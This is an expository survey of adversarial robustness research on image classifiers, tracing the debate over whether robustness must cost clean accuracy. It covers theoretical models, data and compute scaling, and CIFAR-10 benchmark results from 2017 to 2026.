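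The same paper works out how robust training discounts fragile features when each class is a normal distribution. An ordinary classifier divides the gap between the class means in each direction by the variance in that direction, so it relies heavily on directions in which the data barely vary. These are also the directions in which a small push matters most. For small L2 budgets, and with a slightly simplified attacker, robust training keeps the means but replaces each variance $s$ with

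$$\frac{s}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda} + \frac{s^2}{4}} ,$$

where $1/\lambda$ grows with the budget. With $1/\lambda = 0.1$, a variance of 1 becomes about 1.19, but a variance of 0.01 becomes about 0.137. The classifier's weight on the first direction falls by a sixth, while its weight on the second falls by a factor of nearly 14. If the second direction helped to separate the classes, clean accuracy suffers.

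### The published comments

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on these experiments, with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently reproduced the relabelling results, and that nobody reported a failed attempt.

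Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, raised a problem with the random-class version. Attacking an image towards "cat" may also add a faint trace of features that people would recognize in a cat. Since the visible content has no relation to the random labels, a network could learn from that trace. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, where guessing gives 10%. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure is for the ImageNet subset. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so robust features could explain a larger share of the result than Goh suggests. On the next-class version the same method reached only 6.8%, so leaked robust features do not explain that result.

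Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran changed the attack so that each step pushed one network towards the wrong class while keeping ten other networks on the correct one. With a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on 98.6% of the images but fooled a newly trained network in the same way only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. A network trained on the relabelled images learned nothing helpful from the perturbations, scoring 2.5% on the correct labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones.

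Nakkiran's results for ordinary PGD at 8/255 were also weaker than those of Ilyas and colleagues. The new network scored 23.7% on the correct labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones, so at the usual L-infinity budget it relied more on the visible content than on the perturbations. The two experiments also differed in network design and attack settings, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to the norm.

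A second example used images that were all black or all white, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule separates the two classes even under very large perturbations. But a deep network trained until it had memorized the wrong labels changed its prediction on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. The fragility in this example came entirely from overfitting, and removing it would not reduce accuracy.

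Replying in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that both kinds of adversarial example exist. They claimed only that fixing the accidental kind would not be enough, because standard attacks also exploit features that do predict the class. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer and that a new network learned nothing from them, as their explanation of transfer would predict.

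In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the perturbations were needed. Wallace trained a network briefly, used it to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels pass on what the first network has learned, a form of distillation. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this description but argued that the first network passes on useful features. A network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse in a field as a frog, and the second network can learn the same association from that mistake. Distillation also does not explain why the new network learned nothing from Nakkiran's images, since their labels matched the first network's predictions too.

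Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, also criticized the definition of a non-robust feature. He pointed out that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one gives a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, although neither part is both predictive and fragile. Engstrom and colleagues conceded this but noted that such mixtures could not have produced the next-class result, because their useful part would have pointed to the wrong label. Goh also examined linear features for telling trucks from frogs. None of the basic patterns was both useful and fragile on its own, but the sum of many weak, fragile ones was, much like the average in the 2018 model.

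The dispute has continued. *Distill*'s commenters mostly asked where the predictive information came from. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) instead questions how useful that information is, arguing that truly useful features should also let a network learn good general representations of images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions and so cannot keep them fully separate.

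### What the argument needs on real images

The theorem applies to photographs only if their predictive features are fragile at the attacker's actual budget. In the 2018 model, the average of the weak features is useless against a budget of 0.06, but it is still right 97.7% of the time against 0.01, and the conflict between robustness and accuracy nearly disappears. The relabelling experiments are good evidence that CIFAR-10 contains predictive features that an L2 perturbation of 0.5 can change. The evidence is weaker for an L-infinity perturbation of 8/255.

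For robustness to reduce accuracy, the fragile features must also correct mistakes that the robust ones make. If $x_1$ in the model were always right, a classifier could use it alone and be perfectly accurate and robust. Ilyas and colleagues give an example in which ordinary training relies on a fragile feature because it is predictive, while robust training ignores it and still classifies every point correctly. Their experiments show that networks can learn from fragile features, but not that an accurate classifier needs them.

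People seem to be a counterexample to the claim that robustness must reduce accuracy, since they recognize photographs accurately and don't notice small perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues answer that networks outperform people on some image benchmarks, possibly by using fragile features that people ignore. They also argue, more modestly, that even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, today's networks may get part of their accuracy from fragile features and lose it when robust training stops them from using those features. That would explain the drop in clean accuracy as a limitation of current methods and data.

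The stronger claim, that no classifier could avoid the cost, holds only if the classes overlap once the attacker has moved the inputs. They do overlap in the 2018 model, where an attacked input from one class looks statistically just like an ordinary input on which $x_1$ and the weak features disagree, and the best guess for such an input is the other class. For the claim to hold on CIFAR-10, an attacker would have to be able to turn a photograph of a deer into a plausible photograph of a dog without changing any pixel value by more than 8/255. Researchers later tested how likely this is by measuring the distances between images of different classes.

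## 2019 to 2026: the argument that the cost can be avoided

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between classes in four datasets and concluded that the usual perturbations are too small to make the classes overlap. They argue that robust networks lose accuracy because of their training methods. Others agree that an accurate and robust classifier probably exists, but disagree about why it is hard to learn.

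### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues measured the L-infinity distance from each training image and each test image to the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found. Restricted ImageNet is a nine-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Attack budget | Twice the budget | Closest training pair | Closest test and training pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
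| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Two epsilon balls cannot overlap if their centres are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, and all pairs of images with different labels are farther apart than that. On CIFAR-10, the closest such pair differs by 54 brightness levels in at least one colour value, while $2\epsilon$ is only 16. The MNIST budget in the table is 0.1 rather than the usual 0.3, but different digits are far enough apart for 0.3 too.

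The figures leave out a few faulty images. The three removed from SVHN's 73,257 training images were two copies of one picture, labelled 1 and 5, and one very noisy picture. Restricted ImageNet contains three pairs of identical pictures with different labels, and two noisy pictures. No classifier can get both copies of a picture right when their labels differ, but there are too few such pairs to affect average accuracy noticeably.

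### From separated classes to a robust classifier

Yang and colleagues then proved that separated classes always allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Let $X_i$ be the set of all images that can occur in class $i$, and suppose that images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart. The classifier scores each class by its distance from the input, divided by $r$, and chooses the class with the lowest score:

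$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r} \, \min_{z \in X_i} \|x - z\| .$$

An image $x$ from class $y$ has score 0 for $y$, because $x$ belongs to $X_y$, and a score of at least 2 for every other class. If an attacker moves the image by less than $r$, the triangle inequality implies that its distance from each class changes by less than $r$, so each score changes by less than 1. The score for $y$ therefore stays below 1 and the other scores stay above 1, so the classifier still outputs $y$.

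The proof works for any norm and any number of classes. If the closest CIFAR-10 pair in the table were also the closest pair possible, $r$ would be 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

### What a finite sample can show

The theorem concerns every image that a class could contain, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and argue that any closer pairs must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

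This evidence is weaker than it seems, because two images count as far apart if just one of their thousands of values differs a lot. Data can look well separated by this measure even when no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust, as with the model that Tsipras and colleagues constructed in 2018. If someone draws 50,000 inputs from that model, each with 10,000 weak features, the closest pair with different labels will typically be more than 4 apart, about 70 times the attacker's budget of 0.06. These data would look even better separated than CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues point out that the model's classes overlap in theory, because a normal distribution has no outer limit, but a sample of this size would not reveal the overlap.

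They also trained networks on the training and test images together. The CIFAR-10 network reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy, so standard network designs can represent a classifier that is accurate and robust on these images. However, a network can memorize test images it was trained on, so the result does not show that training could find such a classifier without them.

In their ordinary experiments, a PGD-trained network classified 99.8% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 83.5% of the test images. Under a 10-step PGD attack, its accuracy was about 93% on training images and 43.5% on test images. Much of the robustness it learned on the training images did not carry over to new ones. Part of the gap is probably robust overfitting, since training ran for a fixed 120 passes through the data.

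Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the gap. On SVHN, it raised a TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy, still 2.6 points higher than the TRADES network. On CIFAR-10, dropout helped TRADES but slightly lowered the robust accuracy of networks trained with PGD.

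### How correct extra examples can raise clean error

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues showed that robust training can raise clean error even when the learner can represent a perfect, robust classifier. This happens when there is too little data to determine the right classifier. Extra examples can then make some predictions worse, even if their labels are correct.

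They illustrate this with a linear rule, in which the correct output for an input $x$ is $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2 + \theta_3 x_3$. The learner starts with one training example, the input (0, 0, 1), which determines only $\theta_3$. Many sets of weights fit this example. The learner picks the set with the smallest L2 norm, which sets the first two weights to 0.

Now the learner receives a second example, the input (1, 1, 0), with its correct output $\theta_1 + \theta_2$. It stands for the extra examples that robust training adds. The smallest weights that fit both examples split this sum equally, so the first two weights become $(\theta_1 + \theta_2)/2$. Let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ be the average squares of the first two input coordinates, which are uncorrelated. The mean squared errors on new inputs are

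$$\text{one example: } \lambda_1 \theta_1^2 + \lambda_2 \theta_2^2, \qquad \text{two examples: } \tfrac{1}{4}(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)(\theta_1 - \theta_2)^2 .$$

If $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ is positive, the extra example raises the error exactly when

$$\lambda_2(\theta_1 - 3\theta_2) > \lambda_1(3\theta_1 - \theta_2) .$$

For example, let $\theta_1 = 1$, $\theta_2 = 0$, $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$. The extra example raises the error from 1 to 2.75. It moves the first weight from 0 to 0.5, closer to its correct value of 1, but it also moves the second weight from 0, which was correct, to 0.5. Inputs vary much more along the second coordinate, so a mistake in the second weight adds more to the error.

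The harm disappears if inputs vary equally in every direction. With $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$, the extra example lowers the error from 1 to 0.5. The harm also disappears once the training examples cover all directions, because they then determine every weight exactly.

### Robust self-training

The remedy that Raghunathan's group studied is robust self-training, which several other groups had proposed in 2019. It uses unlabelled images to keep the robust model close to an ordinary one:

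1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled images.
2. Use this model to label a large set of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new model robustly on both sets, with a loss on the clean images as well as the attacked ones.

In the linear example, the unlabelled inputs show that the second coordinate varies more than the first. The learner can therefore choose the weights that fit both examples while changing the ordinary model's predictions as little as possible on typical inputs. The first two weights become 10/11 and 1/11, and the error falls to 0.09. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, Raghunathan's group proved that the clean error of robust self-training never exceeds the ordinary model's, and that its robust error equals its clean error.

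The CIFAR-10 experiments used 500,000 unlabelled images and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, which is a weaker test than AutoAttack.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
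| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training improved both clean and robust accuracy compared with robust training on labelled images alone. In the linear theorem the method removes the loss of clean accuracy, but in practice the PGD version was still 4.6 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary self-training on the same images. The unlabelled images seem essential. When Yang and colleagues ran a version without them, it reached 83.9% clean and 41.8% robust accuracy, no better overall than PGD training.

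The loss in accuracy also depends on what the attacker may change. When the attacker could rotate and shift the images instead of altering pixel values, robust training raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

### Too little data

A robust classifier may exist but require more training data than is realistic. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) constructed a task in which the first $d-1$ numbers of each input are randomly 1 or −1, and a fixed but unknown rule determines the label from them. The last number is the label multiplied by a tiny constant. An ordinary classifier can always be right by using only the last number, but an attacker can set that number to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule.

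The rule can be any function, so a learner that sees the label for one combination of numbers learns nothing about the labels for the others. With 27 numbers per input there are about 67 million combinations, and a million training examples cover at most 1/64 of them. The learner can only guess the rest, so its robust accuracy, averaged over the possible rules, is below 51%. The classes are still perfectly separated, because two inputs with different labels must differ by 2 in at least one of the first $d-1$ numbers. Yang and colleagues' theorem therefore applies to this task, but it does not help a learner.

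Prach and Lampert also calculated how many training examples would always be enough for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest one. For images with 3,072 values and classes at least 0.2 apart, their formula gives $37 \times 10^{3072}$ examples for 99% robust accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 0.05. Real images have much more structure than this worst case, so fewer examples should be enough, but class separation alone does not guarantee that.

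They found a milder version of the problem in real images. Some directions in CIFAR-10 account for only a tiny part of the variation between images, yet a network given only those directions can still classify accurately. A small perturbation can overwrite them, so a robust network cannot rely on them and has to learn a harder task.

### Too little computation

A learner may also have enough data but no fast way to use it. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) proved that, for a broad set of tasks, relatively few examples are enough to find a robust classifier if one exists, though the search may take exponential time. Prach and Lampert's task must lie outside that set.

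Bubeck's group then constructed a task that a simple linear classifier can learn quickly without robustness, but that no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn robustly, even for small perturbations. These algorithms use estimated averages over the data instead of individual examples. Later that year, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gave a task with the same difficulty for all efficient algorithms, assuming a standard cryptographic conjecture. For this task, there is a classifier that tolerates perturbations about as large as the inputs. Both tasks are artificial, so they show that computation can be the obstacle to robust learning, but not that it is for photographs.

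A recent result points the other way for a simple kind of data. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, studied inputs with a standard normal distribution and L2 perturbations. They compare their algorithm with the best classifier for which the probability of an input lying within $r$ of the decision boundary is at most $Kr$, for every $r$. The algorithm's error is at most $\tau$ higher than that classifier's, and the probability of an input lying within $r$ of its own boundary is at most a constant times $Kr$. If $Kr$ is no larger than about $\tau$, the running time is roughly

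$$d^{\,K^2/\tau^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs. Up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, this matches the known lower bound for statistical query algorithms that learn the same kind of classifier without having to be robust.

The difficulty they had to overcome is the same one that PGD faces, since finding a polynomial's highest value in a ball is NP-hard. Their algorithm adds an extra input $a$ to the polynomial $Q$ it is learning, and pushes $Q$ to satisfy

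$$\|\nabla_x Q(x, a)\|_2 \le \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}(x, a) .$$

If this holds everywhere, raising $a$ by some amount increases $Q$ at least as much as moving $x$ by the same distance can. $Q(x, r)$ is therefore an upper bound on $Q(x + \delta, 0)$ for every perturbation $\delta$ of length up to $r$, so the algorithm never has to search for the worst one.

For normally distributed data, robustness does not have to make learning much slower. The result does not show whether robustness reduces accuracy, because it compares the algorithm with the best robust classifier rather than the best classifier of any kind.

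### Limited networks and fixed labels

Some researchers have suggested that networks are too small or too simple to be both accurate and robust. This is true of very small networks, as their collapse under PGD training on MNIST showed in 2017. In Yang and colleagues' tests on MNIST at a radius of 0.1, a small network trained with TRADES at its highest setting reached 97.5% clean accuracy, compared with 99.2% after ordinary training. A larger network likewise trained with TRADES reached 99.6%, compared with 99.5% after ordinary training, so it lost no clean accuracy.

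Neither network size nor a lack of smoothness explains the results on CIFAR-10. Wide networks fit the attacked training images well but still do badly on new ones. Yang and colleagues estimated how fast each network's output could change within the epsilon ball, and the average was 426 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 26 after PGD training and 13 after TRADES with its highest setting. Prach and Lampert tested networks designed so that their output cannot change faster than their input. These networks could either fit the training data robustly or generalize well without being robust, but they could not do both at once.

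Adversarial training may also teach networks some wrong labels, because it keeps the original label even when a perturbation changes the true class. Raghunathan's group describes a theoretical study by Min and colleagues in which perturbations large enough to change the true class reduce accuracy even with unlimited data.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found indirect evidence that training on the full ball is sometimes wasteful. They identified CIFAR-10 training images that a network classified correctly but could be made to misclassify with a perturbation a tenth of the usual size. Training with weaker perturbations on these images improved clean accuracy and left robust accuracy almost unchanged, whereas weakening the perturbations on other images made the network much less robust. The images in the first group were close to the network's decision boundary, but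 a person might have no trouble with them, so the experiment does not show that their true labels change within the ball.

### Methods that aim to lower the cost

Adjusting the TRADES setting only moves a network along its trade-off curve, or frontier, between accuracy on clean inputs and accuracy on adversarial ones. A better method shifts the frontier, so that a network can improve on one measure without losing on the other.

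The table compares three recent methods with the robust model each was meant to improve. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Only figures in the same row are comparable, because the networks and attacks differ between rows.

| Method | Attack used in the test | Earlier model, clean / robust | New model, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNUTS | AutoAttack, adapted to the method | 93.3% / 71.1% | 95.2% / 69.7% |
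| Threat Conditional Network, fixed setting | PGD, 20 steps | 84.1% / 43.1% | 87.4% / 45.2% |
| Robust Alignment | AutoAttack | 82.9% / 46.7% | 83.7% / 47.9% |

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combined an ordinary classifier with a robust one, without further training of either. They had noticed that robust networks are much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Their method therefore follows the robust network when it is confident and the ordinary one when it is not. The ordinary network casts a single vote for its preferred class $c$, with weight $1 - \alpha$, and the robust network's probabilities $p_i$ have weight $\alpha$. The combination chooses the robust network's class $k$ over $c$ if

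$$p_k - p_c > \frac{1 - \alpha}{\alpha} .$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$, the robust network needs a lead of 0.67 to override the ordinary one. Before mixing, the method reshapes the robust network's logits to widen the difference between its confident and less confident answers. This step has three parameters, which a search on a laptop can find in seconds.

On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS gained 1.9 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.4 points of robust accuracy, which alone could be just a trade of one for the other. On CIFAR-100, it gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy and lost only 0.87 points of robust accuracy. In a separate test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Bai and colleagues mixed an ordinary network with a TRADES network and got better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than TRADES gave at intermediate settings. A larger TRADES network still did not match the mixture. This is good evidence that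 mixing gives a better trade-off than TRADES alone.

The single vote has no useful gradient, which is a common cause of gradient masking, and Bai and colleagues designed the adapted attack themselves, so the measured robustness may be overstated. This risk is smaller than in many earlier defences because the combination provably gives the right answer whenever the robust network does so by a large enough margin.

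In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained a single network for several budgets. Their Threat Conditional Network takes the expected budget as an extra input and uses it to rescale and shift the values inside the network. During training, they varied the budget at random between 0 and 8/255.

When the perturbation budget given to the network matched the test condition, accuracy was 93.9% on clean images and 45.2% at 8/255, but no single setting achieved both. The setting for clean images gave 11.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, and the setting for 8/255 gave 87.4% clean accuracy. Most of the apparent gain in clean accuracy therefore comes from trading robust accuracy for clean accuracy, and users can benefit from it only if they know in advance whether someone has attacked the image.

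Even with the setting fixed at 8/255, the network beat Hou and Liu's PGD-trained network on both measures. Part of this apparent improvement in the frontier may come from a reduction in robust overfitting, because their PGD-trained network was unusually weak. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of network with PGD and measured 50.3% accuracy under a stronger, 100-step attack. The method also failed badly in one test on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, where a wide network had 21.8% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for one trained only for that budget.

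Wang and colleagues' method, Robust Alignment, weakens the perturbations on training images near the decision boundary. It also attacks two altered copies of each image, blends them, and trains the network so that its prediction for the blend matches the blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies. On CIFAR-10, this raised clean and AutoAttack accuracy by about a point each over PGD training. Across three datasets and two network designs, neither accuracy rose by more than two points. An earlier method that also trains for consistent predictions reached 83.4% clean and 47.7% AutoAttack accuracy on the same network, and Robust Alignment's improvement over it was only about as large as the variation between runs.

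### Whether the limit lies in the data or in learning

Robust models still lose substantial clean accuracy in practice. *VanillaBench* compared 184 robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Models built to resist L-infinity attacks lost an average of 7.6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Only two models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points or less.

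Both explanations fit these figures. The distribution of images may make the loss of accuracy unavoidable for any classifier, as in the 2018 model, or an accurate and robust classifier may exist that present methods fail to find with the data and computation available. Prach and Lampert, like Raghunathan's group, cite human vision in support of the second explanation, but human vision does not show that robust recognition is possible at the 99.5% accuracy that the best ordinary networks reach on CIFAR-10.

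More training images could close the gap in clean accuracy if it comes from a shortage of data, but not if it comes from a limit in the distribution. Raghunathan's group found that the gap between PGD training and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when training sets were small and hurt it as they grew. The two findings may be compatible, because Min and colleagues proved for a simple model with small perturbations that the gap first widens and then closes as data increase. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 labelled training images, too few to show whether the gap would close completely.

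## 2018 to 2026: what data, model size and compute have bought

Researchers have trained robust CIFAR-10 networks on hundreds of millions of images, almost all made by image generators. Since 2017, the best robust accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack has risen from 44% to about 75%, and clean accuracy has also risen. The best ordinary networks still make fewer mistakes on clean images.

### Why robust learning should need more data

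Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, predicted that learning to be robust takes more examples than learning to be accurate. They proved this for a simple problem with two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Each input has $d$ numbers, which follow a normal distribution around the centre of its class:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\theta, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta\|_2 = \sqrt{d} .$$

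The learner estimates the unknown $\theta$ by $w$, the average of $y_i x_i$ over $n$ training examples, and classifies a new input $x$ by the sign of $w^\top x$. If the noise $\sigma$ is at most a small multiple of $d^{1/4}$, one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. For 99% robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$, this learner needs a number of examples proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. No learning algorithm can do much better, because all of them need at least about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples.

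The gap arises because errors in $w$ mostly cancel on clean inputs but add up under attack. Suppose each input has a million numbers, every entry of $\theta$ is 1 or −1, $\sigma$ is 15.8 and $\epsilon$ is 0.25. After one example, the typical error in each entry of $w$ is about 16 times the entry's true size. The average clean score is still four standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the classifier is almost always right on clean inputs. But an attacker can lower the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, which is more than three times the average clean score, so robust accuracy is practically zero. Averaging about 20 examples shrinks the errors enough to make the classifier robust. With a hundred times as many numbers per input, and $\sigma$ enlarged to match, the learner would need about ten times as many examples for robustness.

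In a second model, where every input number is 1 or −1, Schmidt's group found that rounding each perturbed number to the nearer value removes the need for extra data. Thresholding had helped Mądry's MNIST network in the same way. This method doesn't work for photographs, so the theory suggested that CIFAR-10 networks needed more images.

### CIFAR-10 from 44% to 75%

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) added 500,000 unlabelled images to the CIFAR-10 training set, taken from the same web collection as CIFAR-10. Robust self-training on these images raised robust accuracy to 59.5%, 15.5 points above Mądry's network. The images probably account for about half of that gain, because Carmon's group also used the TRADES loss, and in a comparison by Raghunathan's group, unlabelled images raised the accuracy of TRADES under PGD by 7.7 points.

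In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replaced extra images from the web with images generated by a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. With 100 million generated images, their network reached 66.1% robust accuracy. That year's leading network, which used real extra images, reached 66.6%, and its clean accuracy was 3.5 points higher.

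Better generators then closed that gap. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used 50 million images from a newer diffusion model and reached 70.7%. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, gained another 0.4 points through changes to the network's design, including a module that rescales each channel according to its average over the image.

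Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, went back to the standard wide residual network and used a fitted formula to choose its size and the amount of data. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, added a filtering step to the finished network. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, switched to a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns how they relate.

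| Network | Main change | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, 2017 | PGD training | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Carmon, 2019 | 500,000 unlabelled images | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Gowal, 2021 | 100 million generated images | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Wang, 2023 | Better diffusion model | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Peng, 2023 | Altered network design | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| Bartoldson, 2024 | Size and data chosen by formula, more compute | 93.7% | 73.7% |
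| Amini, 2024 | MeanSparse filter | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Wu, 2025 | Vision transformer, longer training | 95.8% | 75.0% |

Most rows differ in more than one way, so the table can't isolate the effect of each change. For a cleaner test of generated data, Wu's group trained the same transformer on different mixtures of real and generated images and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD.

| Share of generated images | Clean | Robust |
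|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Generated images raised both accuracies by about 17 points. The accuracies in the first row are probably lower than they needed to be, because Wu's group trained for 1,000 passes without early stopping, and robust overfitting is severe when a large network is trained on the same 50,000 images that many times. Still, the network trained only on generated images did almost as well as the one trained on the best mixture.

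Robust networks still do much better on the CIFAR-10 training images than on new ones. Amini and colleagues attacked Peng's network with Auto-PGD and measured 93.4% accuracy on training images and 73.9% on test images. On clean images the figures were 99.2% and 93.3%. The gap is more than three times as large under attack, as one would expect if robustness takes more data to learn.

### MeanSparse and its 75.3%

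MeanSparse requires no retraining. Amini's group started from the idea that small variations around a channel's average value tell the network little about the class but give an attacker room to work. They therefore inserted an operator before each activation function that replaces any value close to the average with the average itself:

$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

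Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the training images, and $\alpha$ is usually around 0.2. Collecting these statistics requires one pass through the data, which takes less than two minutes for a large CIFAR-10 network. The operator raised the AutoAttack accuracy of Bartoldson's network from 73.71% to 75.28% and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.05 points.

The operator is flat near the mean, so its gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients, and they ran two checks on a small network. Under the gradient-free Square Attack, the operator raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.3%. They also designed an adaptive attack that avoids changing the values the operator would erase. It lowered the filtered network's accuracy from 53.9% to 53.6%, still above the unfiltered network's 51.6%. But this attack changed only the loss and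 did not replace the flat operator with a smooth substitute when computing gradients, which is how Athalye's group had broken several earlier defences.

Results on ImageNet cast more doubt on the gain. Amini's group reported that MeanSparse raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a large Swin transformer from 59.56% to 62.12%. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) lists the filtered network at 58.92%, below the original unfiltered figure, and a filtered ConvNeXt network at 58.22%, slightly below the 58.5% reported without the filter. A stronger attack would explain both differences. If the same is true on CIFAR-10, the filter may have added little or nothing, and Wu's 75.0% is the more reliable record.

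*VanillaBench* still gave the filtered network's 75.28% as the highest CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench in July 2026. The leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024.

### A scaling law for robust training

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far more data and compute could go. They trained wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using seven generators of varying quality. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, $F$, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. Their best generator had an $F$ of 1.65 and their worst 35.54. With $N$ for the number of weights and $D$ for the number of images, their fitted formula for the loss on attacked test images is

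$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16} .$$

The first term is the loss due to limited model size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. Doubling the number of weights or images shrinks the corresponding term by about 15%. The third term would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Poor images make the third term larger, and they make the second smaller because adding more of them helps less.

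A separate straight-line fit converts the loss into robust accuracy:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L .$$

The next table shows the results of both formulas for a network the size of Bartoldson's best, with 366 million weights and 500 million training images, first with the best available generator and then with a perfect one.

| | Best generator ($F = 1.65$) | Perfect generator ($F = 0$) |
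|---|---|---|
| Loss from model size | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Loss from amount of data | 0.075 | 0.099 |
| Loss that remains | 0.561 | 0.480 |
| Total loss | 0.695 | 0.638 |
| Predicted robust accuracy | 73.6% | 78.0% |

The first prediction is close to the real network's 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. The match is slightly less exact than it looks, because the formula predicts accuracy under a PGD attack, which is usually about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

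About 80% of the loss in the first column comes from the third term. Under the formula, robust accuracy with that generator cannot exceed about 84%, however large the network and dataset become. With perfect images the limit is about 90%, close to the group's estimate of human accuracy on the attacked images.

Getting near that limit would be impractical. Bartoldson's group estimates that human-level robustness would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best GPUs of 2024. Their record network took a little over $10^{21}$ operations. Even at $10^{30}$, the formula gives about 89% accuracy, for a network with roughly 3 trillion weights trained on 45 trillion images.

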